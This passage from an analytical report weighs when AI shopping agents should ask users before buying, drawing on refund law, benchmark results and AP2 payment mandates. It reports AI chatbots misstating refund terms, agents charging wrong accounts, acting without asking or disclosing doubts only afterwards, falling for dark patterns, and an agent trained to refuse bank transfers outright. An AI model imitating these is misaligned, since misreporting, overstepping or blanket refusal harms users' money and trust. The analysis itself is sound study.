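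These refund rights were still in force in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Airline delay rule that could affect hotel, meal vouchers pushed back*. They may become narrower. Cozen O'Connor's *DOT Signals Deregulatory Shift for Aviation Consumer Protection* (2026) reports that the Department of Transportation plans to redefine the cancellations that entitle passengers to a refund. Until July 2027, it also won't enforce refunds for flights that the airline has renumbered but not otherwise changed significantly.

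A user with a worthless ticket may therefore do better to keep it for a while. If cancelling on 8 February would recover nothing, they lose nothing by waiting, and the airline might change its schedule before 19 March. The agent could watch for a schedule change, since people forget dull tasks like this.

If the flight had been on 5 February, the user would have had no federal right to a refund, even two hours after booking. The agent has no reason to expect that the user can undo such a purchase unless the airline's own terms are more generous.

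Asking is also worthwhile when the 24-hour rule applies. If users catch 90% of mistakes, asking about a $400 fare that the user can cancel within a day prevents about $6 of the $7 average loss. That is less than half of the $16 that asking was worth for the nonrefundable fare, but well above the $1 that a question costs in the earlier examples.

If an airline accidentally lists a first-class ticket from New York to Dubai for $1, it can cancel the booking, but it has to refund the price and cover reasonable expenses such as a nonrefundable hotel. An agent that looks for bargains is especially likely to find these fares. It should probably wait before booking anything else for the trip, because if the airline cancels, the user would have to document those expenses and claim them back.

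### Hotels, rental cars and event tickets

Article 16(l) of the directive excludes several services from the right of withdrawal if the contract is for a specific date or period. They include hotel rooms, car rental, catering and leisure activities. The seller sets aside a room or a seat for the buyer and may not find anyone else to take it if the buyer withdraws.

*CTS Eventim* (2022), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, applied this to tickets from an intermediary. In November 2019, a German consumer bought tickets on CTS Eventim's website for a concert in Brunswick the following March. The authorities prevented the concert because of the pandemic. She asked for €207.90 back, including extra costs, but received a €199 voucher from the organizer.

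A court in Bremen doubted that the exclusion could protect CTS Eventim, because the company was only selling access to the concert, not putting it on. The court also argued that when a customer withdraws months before an event, the seller has time to resell the tickets.

The Court of Justice disagreed on both points. It reasoned that selling access to a concert is itself a service "related to" leisure, so an intermediary can rely on the exclusion if the organizer would bear the risk of an empty seat and the event has a set date or period. CTS Eventim's contract seemed to put that risk on the organizer, because it made the organizer responsible for refunds, but the Court left the Bremen court to check this.

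The Court also held that it makes no difference whether the seller could resell the ticket. If an agent buys the wrong seat for a popular concert eight months away, its user therefore has no right to withdraw, even if they notice ten minutes later and the seat would sell again within the hour. This seems harsh on the buyer, but it makes the rule easier to apply, because the agent doesn't have to predict demand and can assume that the right doesn't cover any ticket with a date on it.

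There may be an exception for a professional reseller that buys tickets outright and bears the loss if they don't sell. A withdrawal would then leave the reseller, not the organizer, with the empty seat, so the Court's first condition would fail. An agent could hardly tell from a checkout page whether the seller bears that loss. But sellers must tell buyers before the purchase if there is no right of withdrawal, so the agent can look for that statement. If it finds none, it should still ask, because a seller's failure to include the statement doesn't create a right of withdrawal.

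Without that legal right, whether the buyer can get a refund depends on the rate the agent chooses. Hotels often offer the same room at a lower prepaid, nonrefundable rate and at a higher rate with free cancellation until a set date. An agent told to find the cheapest room will tend to choose the prepaid rate. A developer might prefer the refundable rate so that the agent can book without asking.

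Paying extra for free cancellation can be an expensive way to avoid asking the user. Suppose a room costs €300 prepaid or €330 with free cancellation, and the agent gets 5% of bookings wrong.

| What the agent does | Extra cost of the rate | Cost of asking | Average loss from mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books the prepaid rate without asking | €0 | €0 | €15 | €15 |
| Asks, then books the prepaid rate | €0 | €1 | €1.50 | €2.50 |
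| Books the flexible rate without asking | €30 | €0 | €0 | €30 |

The figures in the table are for a user who catches 90% of mistakes when asked and, with the flexible rate, always notices a mistake in time to cancel. The second assumption favors the flexible rate, but that rate is still the most expensive choice. It would be cheaper than asking only if it added less than €2.50 to the price.

The flexible rate can still be the right choice because the user's plans might change. If there is a 20% chance they won't travel, the prepaid rate loses them €60 on average, twice the extra cost of the flexible one. The agent can't know how likely a change of plans is without asking, so it makes sense to show both rates in the question.

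### Digital goods

Buyers of downloads and other digital content in the EU start with a 14-day right of withdrawal, but they usually have to give it up to get the content at once. Under Article 16(m), the right ends once the supply has begun if three further conditions hold:

- The buyer expressly agreed in advance that the supply could begin during the 14 days.
- The buyer acknowledged that they would lose the right.
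- The seller confirmed this in a form the buyer can keep, such as an email.

At a checkout, the first two may be a single box to tick. An agent trying to finish its task will tick it, which makes the purchase much harder to undo. Its developer may have decided that the agent didn't need to ask because the purchase could be undone.

Suppose an agent buys a €60 digital game for the wrong console. While the right of withdrawal applies, recourse might succeed 95% of the time and take €1 worth of the user's effort, since there is nothing to send back. If the agent makes mistakes on 5% of purchases and users catch 90% of those mistakes when asked, asking is worth about €0.18. Once the agent ticks the box waiving that right, the user depends on the store's own refund policy. If refund requests succeed 10% of the time, asking is worth about €2.43. If asking costs €0.80, the agent should therefore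 ask only when the purchase requires ticking the box.

It is less clear whether the agent ticking the box counts as the user's consent. The directive requires the consumer's "prior express consent", and the user may never have seen the box. A store would argue, as with the coat's express delivery, that the agent's consent is as valid as its order. This argument is good if the user gave the agent broad authority to buy digital goods, but weaker if they only named a game and a price.

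If the consent, the acknowledgment or the seller's confirmation is missing, the user can withdraw from the purchase and owes nothing for what the store has already supplied. But someone who has lost €60 is unlikely to go to court over it. The agent can avoid the problem by mentioning the loss of the right to withdraw when it asks the user about the purchase, in words such as "You won't be able to return this once the download starts."

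The agent might also leave the box unticked and wait, if the store allows that. An agent buying a birthday present three weeks early has no reason to give up the right for an immediate download. If the store sells only with immediate access, the agent has to choose between giving up the right and not buying.

A user who asks for a digital service subscription to start immediately can still withdraw within 14 days, but they pay for the part they have received. Someone who withdraws from a €120 annual plan for online storage after 10 days would owe about €3.29. The right to withdraw ends earlier only if the seller has already performed the whole service, which can't happen within 14 days on an annual plan.

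For downloads and services, the 14 days start when the agent makes the contract. No parcel arrives to alert the user, as one would with a coat. A user who ignores the agent's messages for two weeks may first learn about a subscription from their card statement, after the right to cancel has expired.

### Custom-made, perishable and unsealed goods

Some physical goods are also outside the right of withdrawal, either from the start or after the buyer does something to them.

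| Goods | Example of an agent's mistake | When the right ends |
|---|---|---|
| Made to the buyer's specifications or clearly personalized | A ring engraved "Katherine" instead of "Catherine" | There is none |
| Likely to spoil or expire quickly | Flowers for the wrong day | There is none |
| Sealed for health or hygiene reasons | Lipstick in the wrong shade | When the user breaks the seal |
| Sealed recordings or software | A film on the wrong type of disc | When the user breaks the seal |
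| Impossible to separate from other items after delivery | The wrong heating oil | When it goes into a tank that already has oil in it |
| Single newspapers and magazines | The wrong issue | There is none, though subscriptions have one |

The engraved ring is a strong case for asking. The directive's text makes no exception for a jeweler who hasn't started work, so the user may be unable to withdraw even a minute after ordering. When the agent asks, it should show the user the engraving exactly as it typed it.

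The user can still return the lipstick when it arrives. The agent could order it without asking and send a message on the day of delivery telling the user to check the shade on the box before opening it. The message takes less of the user's attention than a question at checkout, and it comes when they have the product in their hands. It won't help if someone else in the household opens the parcel.

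An agent can't count on the new withdrawal button for custom-made goods, perishable goods or certain hotel bookings. According to Mondaq, the button requirement excludes these purchases.

### Payments without card disputes

The way an agent pays can also remove recourse. If it pays by bank transfer, gift card or stablecoin, the user can't get a chargeback and generally has to rely on the recipient to send the money back. A stablecoin is a digital token designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar.

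This makes little difference when the agent made the mistake and the shop is honest. A card dispute probably wouldn't have helped with the wrong headphones anyway, and a shop that accepts returns can refund a bank transfer. In the EU, the right of withdrawal doesn't depend on how the buyer paid. The seller must refund the buyer by the same means of payment unless the buyer expressly agrees to another, so someone who paid with a gift card may get only store credit.

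The payment method matters much more when the seller never intended to deliver. A buyer who paid such a seller by transfer instead of by card has probably lost the money. Suppose a shop offers $2 off $120 headphones to anyone who pays by transfer, and that card disputes recover the price 90% of the time when nothing arrives. The discount is worth taking only if fewer than about one in 54 such shops fail to deliver. That seems a safe assumption for a well-known retailer, but not for an unfamiliar shop that pushes buyers away from cards.

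AARP reports that OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to "actively refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers", which takes the decision away from the user. Refusing protects users if the agent has misread an account number or followed a scammer's instructions. But it also prevents the agent from paying a landlord or small business that accepts only transfers, even if the user has checked every detail.

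Gift cards can defeat a restriction to credit card payments, because an agent can buy a gift card with a credit card. A fraudulent shop might tell the agent that it accepts only gift cards from a large retailer. If the agent buys a $120 card from the retailer and gives the shop the code, the shop can spend the balance and send nothing. The retailer has delivered what the agent ordered, so the user can't claim that the goods never came, and the shop took no credit card payment that the user could dispute. The user might still argue that the fraud made the original charge unauthorized, but that is much harder to prove than a missing parcel. An agent should therefore ask before buying a gift card and say what it plans to do with the code.

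## Whether agents and users can use recourse in time

Recourse protects the user only if the agent or user can tell before buying that a purchase is refundable and can then get the refund before the deadline. Either step can fail, even with a large, reputable seller.

### Half of a "full refund"

Jason Wagner booked an all-inclusive vacation in Mexico through Expedia, an online travel agency, for $3,519. According to Elliott Confidential's *When a chatbot makes a mistake, do you have to pay?*, Expedia's AI chatbot assured him that he could cancel within 24 hours for a "full refund", but he got only half of his money back when he cancelled. Wagner says the chatbot misled him, but this is his account, and Expedia may see it differently.

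One possible explanation is that a package combines several purchases with different terms. Pine AI, which sells AI help with refunds, says users often complain about packages in which one nonrefundable part blocks the whole refund. It also says customers can't get back the service fees Expedia charges at booking. Pine AI gains if refunds look difficult, but its point about packages is plausible. If half of what Wagner paid was for flights he could cancel and half was for a nonrefundable hotel, the chatbot may have applied the flight terms to the whole package. The US 24-hour rule wouldn't have settled the matter, because it binds airlines, not agencies.

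A shopping agent that made the same mistake would badly misjudge whether to ask. With the earlier assumptions (5% of orders are wrong, users catch 90% of mistakes, and undoing one costs $10), asking about a fully refundable package is worth 45 cents. If cancelling a $3,519 package returns half the price, asking is worth about $80. An agent should therefore check the refund terms for each part of a package.

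A similar dispute about an airline's chatbot did reach a ruling. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, after his grandmother died. According to Manatt's *AI Gone Wild*, the chatbot suggested that he buy a regular ticket and request a partial refund within 90 days. He did so, but an employee told him that the airline didn't offer such refunds. A tribunal in British Columbia found in his favor and awarded him C$650.88. Kiplinger's *Yes, Air Canada Must Pay A Partial Refund For Its Chatbot Error* describes the airline as financially responsible for the chatbot's mistake.

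The ruling doesn't bind American courts, but it is encouraging for customers like Wagner. However, it came in 2024, more than a year after the conversation. An agent that relies on a seller's chatbot should save the exchange, since the user may need to prove what it said. If the user's own agent makes up the refund policy, the user has a much weaker claim because the seller promised nothing.

### Terms that are hard to read at checkout

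Refund terms depend on the fare, the seller, the country and the time, as the airline tickets and Nike's cancellation windows showed. Even a clearly stated deadline can be ambiguous. In an older case, Expedia told a customer it would refund a $102 hotel booking, then refused. *Expedia promised me a full refund of my hotel fee*, a column on the consumer site Elliott.org, quotes Expedia as saying that the hotel required cancellation 48 hours before the check-in date, in the hotel's local time.

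Suppose a guest in New York is due to check in to a Berlin hotel at 3 pm on a Friday in winter. If the hotel counts the 48 hours back from the check-in time, the cancellation deadline is 9 am on Wednesday in New York. If it counts from the start of the check-in date, the deadline is 6 pm on Tuesday, 15 hours earlier. An agent can easily convert the time zone, but it also has to know which moment the hotel counts from. If it can't find out, it should use the earlier deadline.

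The checkout page may show none of this and just link to the full terms. An agent can open the link but has to realize it needs to.

### Whether agents look for what they can't see

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* tests a comparable problem. In one of its 16 tasks, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but the airline has two reservations under that name, so the agent should ask which one the user means. The paper varies how much the search tool reveals and records how often agents cancel a reservation anyway. Its "newest models" are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra.

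| What the search shows | Earlier agents went ahead | Newest models went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation, and only one exists | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no warning | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, and the tool's description says it returns only the first | 84% | 38–81% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
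| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

The figures average all 16 tasks, which involve cancellations and similar actions rather than refund terms. An agent at a checkout page that hides its terms is in much the same position. The newest models were careful when something beside the result pointed to a problem, but almost always went ahead when nothing did. The limit in the tool's description is probably the closest equivalent to fine print, and it prompted much less caution than a note next to the result.

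The paper also proves that extra caution can't make up for missing information. If everything an agent can read is the same in two situations, the agent must be equally likely to act without asking in both. An instruction to be more careful lowers that chance by the same amount in both.

If a checkout page looked identical for refundable and nonrefundable fares and had no link to the terms, an agent might buy 90% of each without asking. A stricter instruction could lower that to 40%, but the agent would then ask about refundable fares just as often as nonrefundable ones. To ask only about the nonrefundable fares, it would need another source of information, such as a page of fare rules.

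The newest models' behavior with the vague note fits this argument. The models went ahead in just 4–13% of runs even when only one reservation existed, because the note didn't make clear whether there was another. A notice like "restrictions may apply" could similarly make a careful agent ask about every fare.

Instructions did help when the agent could see the problem. In the paper, adding a line that told agents to ask if a description fit several records reduced the earlier agents' rate of going ahead from 54% to 9% when the count was two. But even when there was only one match, 16 of the 36 agents given this line went ahead at most a quarter of the time. A developer who relied on such a line might get an agent that asks about nearly everything.

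### When the agent can undo its action

In the tests above, the tool's description said that the action was permanent. Thirteen of the earlier agents also received a description that said the action could be undone at any time, along with a tool for restoring the record. Each of these agents took three of the tests this way, about 80 times per test.

When the tool's description said that it returned only the first match, three of the agents went ahead 29 to 38 percentage points more often than they did with the permanent action.

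The paper accepts that an agent may act on an uncertain assumption if it tells the user about it while the action can still be undone. Buying first requires the same notice, but as noted earlier, most of the agents rarely told the user.

An agent can also tell the user too late. In the permanent version of the test with a count, the model Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other reservation in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only after it had carried out the cancellation. A shopping agent would do the same if it bought a final-sale coat and then mentioned that it hadn't been sure of the size.

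One argument for buying first is that ordinary software can reliably send the user a notice. That argument is weaker if the notice leaves out the agent's doubts. Software can report that the agent bought a medium coat for €90, but it can't report that the agent was guessing between medium and large unless the agent recorded that doubt when it placed the order. Without that information, a user who reads the notice could easily miss the mistake.

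The paper didn't test the newest models with an action that could be undone, so it is unclear how current agents would handle one. When actions were permanent, these models were far more careful than the earlier agents, asking the user a question in 80–100% of runs in three versions of the two-reservation test. They might ask less often if a mistake seemed easy to fix.

### Tests of airline cancellation rules

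Tau-bench, a benchmark the company Sierra released in June 2024, measures how well agents apply refund rules. One AI acts as an airline's customer service agent and another plays the customer. The service agent has to follow the airline's written policy when it books, changes or cancels flights. A shopping agent is in the customer's position, but it also has to work out whether a booking qualifies for a refund.

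Sierra reports that in the first results, agents based on models such as GPT-4 solved fewer than half of the tasks, and only about 25% when they had to succeed at the same task eight times in a row. If an agent had an independent 50% chance on every attempt, it would do that on about one task in 256, so the agents must have been reliable on some tasks and bad at others. A good average score therefore doesn't mean that an agent will understand a particular fare.

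Scores have risen since then. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Airline* lists results for 20 models on the benchmark's second version, with an average of 58.8% and a best score of 76.5%. All of these results are self-reported, and none is verified. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) ran three models four times on each of the 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 succeeded 60% of the time, Kimi-K2-Thinking about 48% and Mistral-Large-3 about 40%. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so the best current models may do considerably better.

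An agent can fail a task without misunderstanding the rules, because some tasks are faulty and the simulated customers make mistakes. According to Princeton researchers' page on *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the original 50 tasks have known problems, including incorrect answer keys and contradictory policies. In *SEATauBench* (2026), an AI judge found critical errors by the simulated customer in 38 of 150 English conversations, and by the agent in 81.

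But some of the failures are clearly the agent's fault. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes one agent that refunded a customer $200 for a delay when the instructions allowed $100. Another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget.

### Policies with more than one answer

Cao, who works at the travel technology company Amadeus, found that some of the airline tasks have no single correct answer. A customer can cancel if they meet any one of four conditions, but the booking software doesn't check these conditions, so the agent has to decide whether the customer qualifies. Seven of the 50 tasks depend on something the policy leaves unclear.

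For instance, the policy doesn't let customers change a basic economy flight. It lets them upgrade to a better cabin, and customers in better cabins can change flights. It doesn't say whether someone can upgrade and then change. The benchmark's third version allows this in one task and forbids it in another, without changing the policy.

This could matter a lot to the user with the $400 ticket for the wrong date. If an upgrade costs $80 and the airline then allows the change, the user has saved the ticket for $80 plus any difference in fare. If the airline refuses, they have lost $480 instead of $400. Ignoring the fare difference, upgrading is worthwhile if there is more than a 20% chance the airline will agree. A cautious agent would ask both the airline and the user before paying for the upgrade.

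Ambiguity explains only part of the low scores. GPT-5's success rate rises to just 64.5% when the seven affected tasks are excluded. In the earlier example of a $100 ticket, the agent needed to be about 90% sure that the ticket was refundable to buy it without asking. The benchmark doesn't measure this confidence, but its results give little reason to trust an agent's own reading of complicated fare rules.

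Retail orders were much easier to judge. In the benchmark's shop, what the agent can do depends mostly on whether an order is "pending" or "delivered", and the software rejects requests that break the rules. Cao found two gaps in the retail policy, but neither affected the results. Two policies are too few to tell whether the simpler rules or the software checks made retail orders easier to judge. Either way, sellers could help agents considerably if their software showed whether an order is refundable, how much the buyer would get back and by when.

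### When the shop's agent makes the mistake

A user can ask for a cancellation in time and still not get it if the shop's AI agent cancels the wrong order. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* tested this with 87 retail tasks from tau-bench. It added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the user. The benchmark's lookup tool returns only the first match, so the shop's agent sometimes saw only the wrong customer.

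When a second customer was involved, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The earlier agents completed only about 10–12% of the requests, compared with about 65% when there was no second customer.

When the lookup required a matching street address, the agents never changed the wrong account, and they completed 66.5% of requests. Since the researchers created the shared names on purpose, the test doesn't show how often agents change the wrong account in real shops. But a user's agent should check that the cancellation notice has the right order number. Otherwise, the cancellation window could close while the user believes the order is canceled.

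### What undoing costs

A user who gets a full refund may still have to pay much more for a replacement. Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services* (2026), a law firm's discussion of AI travel booking, notes that a last-minute hotel room could cost three times as much as the original. If an agent books a $200 room for the wrong night and the right one now costs $600, the user is $400 worse off after a full refund. Under the earlier rule, that loss alone makes asking worth $18. The law firm suggests that contracts with these services specify whether reimbursement covers the price difference, change fees and ground transportation.

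Refunds can also be slow. *What happened to the 24-hour cancellation policy, Expedia?*, an older Elliott.org column, warns that a refund for a cancelled flight can take up to two credit card billing cycles to appear. A user who carries a card balance at 24% interest would pay about $16 in interest while waiting two months for a $400 refund.

When several companies are involved, each can send the customer to another. In *Why can't I get a refund for my canceled Alaska Airlines flight*, a traveler had the airline's confirmation of the cancellation and records of every conversation, but still had to keep pressing Expedia for the money. The column advises customers to demand a refund in writing within 30 days and to complain to the US Department of Transportation if the company won't pay. People tend to write to a consumer advocate after unusually bad experiences, so these cases don't show how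 long a typical refund takes.

Agents could make recourse easier to use by keeping records, tracking deadlines and sending reminders, which are tedious for people but easy to automate. If some companies delay in the hope that customers will give up, an agent that follows up every week could improve the user's chances of success.

Disputing the charge also costs the seller money. Payment processors typically charge a fee for each dispute. If the fee is $15, a shop that loses a dispute over $80 shoes and never gets them back is out $95, plus delivery. An ordinary return is usually better for both sides, because the shop gets the shoes back and the user doesn't have to prove anything.

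A dispute may also have no suitable category, as with the white headphones. Eaton (2026), in *Agentic Commerce*, describes a similar case in which an agent buys a television within the user's size and budget limits, but the user then decides it was the wrong choice. Eaton's company, Chargebacks911, sells dispute services to businesses and benefits if they worry about such cases.

An agent that keeps ordering without asking because returns are easy could gradually make them harder. A shop that tracks returns, as Nike does, may become less willing to accept them from a customer who makes many. A user whose agent places 200 orders a year and gets 5% wrong would make ten extra returns. If that lowered the chance that a shop accepts the next return from 95% to 80%, asking about an $80 pair of shoes would be worth $1.08 instead of $0.61.

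### Whether an agent can return an order

Ergomania argues that companies have designed carefully for agents that buy things but hardly at all for agents that return them. In its example, an agent orders an office chair for under €300, and the chair arrives defective. The agent can't return the chair because a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out, blocks the agent from the shop's site. The agent also never created an account, so it can't open the order history, and the shop's returns system has no way to accept an agent's credentials. The user has to phone customer service.

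This is a design agency's hypothetical case and wasn't tested on real shops. Some sellers already do better, such as Amazon, which accepts spoken cancellations, and Target, which allows returns through approved agents. In the EU, buyers can also avoid the problem by withdrawing from a purchase by email. The difficulty is probably greatest when an independent agent deals with a shop that hasn't approved it.

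Subscriptions can be harder to fix. In Ergomania's hypothetical example, the business owner whose agent upgraded a €15 plan to a €150 one logs in to switch back. The provider's site can't make the change because the subscription is tied to the agent's authorization. Ergomania says that in many cases the owner would have to revoke all of the agent's permissions to stop this one charge. If the agent also paid for web hosting, the owner might have to choose between paying €135 too much and risking an interruption to the website.

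An agent can avoid some of these problems by using the user's account with the shop, giving an email address the user reads, and saving the order number and refund terms. But the account that lets an agent return the chair may also have a saved card, as Fowler's did. Shops could solve this by giving agents separate permissions, so that an agent could cancel or return an order without being able to place one.

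## Which checkout steps each view would gate

Suppose a user in Ireland asks an agent to make five purchases:

- running shoes for €80, with free returns
- a hotel room for €330, with free cancellation until two days before arrival
- a nonrefundable flight within Europe for €400
- an e-book for €12, which the shop supplies only if the buyer gives up the right of withdrawal
- a first order of fresh groceries for €60

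The next table shows what the agent would probably do under each of the four views. These answers are inferences from the arguments for each view, not published policies or test results, and a defender of any view could reasonably change some of them.

| Purchase | Confirm every purchase | Buy first, undo later | Ask only when hard to undo | Guarantee refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes | Asks | Buys, then notifies | Buys, then notifies | Relies on a mandate |
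| Hotel | Asks | Buys, then notifies | Buys, then notifies | Relies on a mandate |
| Fare | Asks | Notifies, waits, then buys | Asks | Relies on a mandate |
| E-book | Asks | Notifies, waits, then buys | Asks | Relies on a mandate |
| Groceries | Asks | Buys, then notifies | Asks | Relies on a mandate |
| Questions at checkout | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0, but the user signs beforehand |

Under a strict buy-first policy, the agent would also buy the fare and the e-book immediately, but a delay is safer when there is no refund. The agent can order the groceries right away because the user can probably still cancel until someone starts picking the order.

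An agent that asks only when a purchase is hard to undo would ask about the fare, the e-book and the groceries if it goes by classes, but would ask less often if it compares costs. Under the earlier assumptions (5% of orders are wrong, users catch 90% of mistakes and a question costs €1), asking about the fare is worth about €16. If the user has a 10% chance of a refund on the e-book, asking is worth only €0.49, less than the question costs, so the agent should just buy it. If there is a 30% chance of cancelling the groceries in time, asking is worth €1.90, so the agent should ask. Once the agent has placed the same grocery order for months and gets only 1% wrong, that value falls to €0.38, and the agent should ask only about the fare.

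The zero for guaranteed refunds is misleading. Under AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user who won't be at checkout signs a mandate listing acceptable items and, if they wish, acceptable shops. Each mandate covers only one checkout, so five purchases from five sellers would take five mandates. The user could sign them all at once, but would make about as many decisions as if they had confirmed each order, and with less information. A seller can also bring the user back to confirm if the request doesn't name a specific product, which seems likely for groceries.

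### Choices before the commit step

Counting questions at checkout also misses a change in where the agent needs to ask. If the agent skips the question because a purchase is refundable, it has to watch for the steps that determine whether the purchase can be refunded, and many of them come before payment.

| Earlier step | What the agent might choose | What the user gives up | What the commit step shows |
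|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel rate | The prepaid rate, at €300 instead of €330 | Free cancellation | A lower price |
| E-book waiver | An immediate download | The right of withdrawal | The same price |
| Free trial | A free week that renews at €12 a month | €12 a month until someone cancels | A charge of €0 |
| Payment method | A bank transfer, for €2 off | A card dispute if nothing arrives | A lower price |

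A rule based only on the amount due at the commit step would miss all four. The trial is the clearest case, since it costs nothing on the day but up to €144 over the following year.

Rating each action separately doesn't solve this. *Task-State Governance* gives toggling an unsubmitted checkbox as an example of a fully reversible action. The waiver box fits that description because the agent can untick it before placing the order. But if the agent orders with the box ticked, the user usually loses the right to withdraw once the download starts. The agent therefore has to consider its earlier choices when it decides whether to ask about the order.

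Waghmare and Sufi's classifier could support this, because its rules can depend on the details of an action. They advise developers to lower an action's class only for a narrowly defined form known to be safer, not because an obvious warning sign is missing. For the hotel, the rule would have to find a statement that cancellation is free until a certain date, not just the absence of the word "nonrefundable".

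At the fictional airline in the tau-bench tests, choices made at booking can affect whether a customer can cancel later. The airline's policy, reproduced in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), lets customers cancel any booking within 24 hours. After that, they can always cancel a business fare, but they can cancel an economy fare only if they have insurance and a qualifying reason, or if the airline has cancelled the flight. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) notes that customers can add the insurance only when they first book.

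An agent might therefore buy the insurance to keep the ticket refundable. But in *MemComposer* (2026), a paper about giving agents useful memories of past tasks, a service agent explains that the insurance covers only health and weather. If the shopping agent booked the wrong date, the user would have paid for insurance that didn't help, and only the business fare would have protected them.

Shops may also steer agents through dark patterns, which are designs that push people into decisions they didn't intend to make. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) used test pages with a premium subscription labeled "Recommended" at checkout and a pre-ticked consent box. An agent that accepts whatever the page suggests could easily sign up for a trial that renews.

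Agents have been vulnerable to such designs. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) ran agents three times on each of 88 scenarios, each containing one dark pattern. The two most vulnerable agents, Skyvern and BrowserUse, had susceptibility rates of 72.3% and 69.3%. They also had some of the highest task completion rates, so an agent that is good at finishing purchases isn't necessarily good at avoiding traps. Current agents may do better. Developers could check with *SusBench* (2025), which adds dark patterns to live pages on 55 purchase-related websites.

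It is hard to tell how many existing agents stop at these earlier steps. In the audit by *When Agents Act Unwatched*, only six of the 63 public sources clearly showed where an agent's checkpoints were.

OpenAI's June 2026 guide tells developers "Do not ask early", which avoids needless questions. But if a developer follows this literally, the user sees the hotel room only after the agent has chosen the rate. The guide says agents should always ask before subscribing to notifications, but it doesn't mention trials that renew, withdrawal waivers or fare classes, so developers would have to add these themselves.

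### Designs that use the refund terms

An agent can ask about an earlier choice without asking more often. It can compare the hotel's rates, then ask once, "€300 with no refund, or €330 with free cancellation until 6 pm on 3 March, Berlin time?" If the user's answer also authorizes the booking, the agent doesn't need to ask again at the commit step unless something changes.

To show the terms reliably, the agent needs them in a form software can read. In AP2's sample order for $199 sneakers, the shop signs details that include the price and "30-day returns". Third-party code for the older version of the protocol, docs.rs' *a2a-ap2 0.3.1*, has a field for the refund period, set to 30 in a test. With a signed return policy, the user could also prove in a dispute what the shop had promised. But AP2 leaves the contents of the order to other standards, so a shop doesn't have to include its return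 policy.

Developers can use ordinary software to stop the agent at a waiver. In an example from OpenAI's current guide, an agent fills in a visitor badge for someone called Mira. A program checks each action before it runs, and allows the agent only to type that name and click the button that creates the badge. A shopping program could similarly hold any click on a box that mentions the right of withdrawal until the user agrees. The program would have to recognize the box, which is harder on an unfamiliar website than in a two-part form.

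The agent could also choose refundable purchases by default. The older version of AP2 supported this, and its mandate for "cool red shoes" required the purchase to be refundable. In the code on docs.rs, that requirement is optional, but the user has to confirm the cart unless the mandate waives confirmation. In the current version of AP2, the built-in conditions on orders cover only shops and items. Developers can add a refundability condition, but they have to define its data format and how the shop should check it. The current version can already restrict how the agent pays, so a user could rule out bank transfers.

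Defaulting to the refundable option makes most sense when it costs little or nothing, such as when the agent pays by credit card instead of bank transfer. An extra €30 for free cancellation is too much to pay just to avoid asking the user a question, as the earlier comparison of hotel rates showed.

For purchases with no refund, the agent can hold the order before submitting it. The closest documented example is AP2's execution date, which lets a mandate set a later day for the payment. This delays the payment but not necessarily the order, and the documentation doesn't describe a way for the user to object during the wait. AP2's sample mandate also expires an hour after signing, so a longer hold would need a mandate that lasts longer.

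For goods the user can return, a pre-approved spending budget works better. AP2's budget settings are easy to misread, though. A "monthly" mandate seems to allow only one payment a month, so a user who wants several purchases within a €200 budget would need the "on demand" setting. The budget also doesn't limit spending to refundable purchases. Without a separate check, the agent could spend the whole €200 on a ticket that the user can't return.

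The agent can also remind the user before a cancellation window closes. Public documentation doesn't seem to include an example of a shopping agent doing this, though it's simple to work out when to send the reminder if the agent saved the terms when it bought. Suppose 90% of users would notice a wrong hotel booking in time without a reminder, and 98% would with one. If the agent gets 5% of bookings wrong, a reminder about the €330 room is worth about €1.30. The agent can skip the reminder if the user has already said the booking is right, and people would be less likely to ignore reminders if they got fewer of them.

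### When the agent doesn't know the terms

These designs can do harm if the agent is wrong about the refund terms. If it mistakes a final purchase for a refundable one, it may buy the item without asking and tell the user there is plenty of time to return it.

For 61 of the 481 tools Waghmare and Sufi could compare, using the tools' standard hints instead of the researchers' own labels changed whether the agent had to ask. With the hints, the agent would have asked unnecessarily about 41 tools and failed to ask about 20 that required it. These figures are only a rough guide because the labels were drafts that a reviewer often disagreed with.

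A seller's agent can also be wrong. *MemComposer* includes one conversation in which a service agent incorrectly reported a refund of $60.78 for each of two laptops, and another in which an agent twice offered a customer a $100 travel certificate that the airline's policy didn't allow. A shopping agent that used either figure to decide whether to ask could expect money the user would never get.

Labels may also affect how carefully users check. *Task-State Governance* tested TaskVM, a prototype that labels actions this way, in a study with 37 people. Participants had more trust and felt more in control of recovery with TaskVM than with a chat interface, even though the agents' results were the same in both. TaskVM differed from the chat interface in several ways, so the labels may not explain the increase. But if they contribute, a wrong "refundable" label could make users less likely to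 check.

The next table uses invented figures to compare three ways to handle unknown terms. An agent makes 100 purchases of €100 each. Recourse succeeds 95% of the time for 80 of them and 10% of the time for the other 20. Undoing a purchase costs €10, and the other assumptions are the same as before.

| How the agent handles unknown terms | Questions | Cost of asking | Loss from mistakes | Total |
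|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats them as irreversible and always asks | 100 | €100 | €15 | €115 |
| Treats them as refundable and never asks | 0 | €0 | €149 | €149 |
| Finds out the terms and asks about final sales | 20 | €20 | €67 | €87 |

As with the $100 ticket earlier, treating purchases with unknown terms as irreversible is the better default unless more than about 90% of them are refundable. But if being asked 100 questions lowered the share of mistakes that users caught to 60%, always asking would cost about €160, which is more than never asking would cost.

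Checking the return terms is better than either default if it costs less than about €0.28 per purchase. An agent can usually open a returns page for less than that, but it may misread the page.

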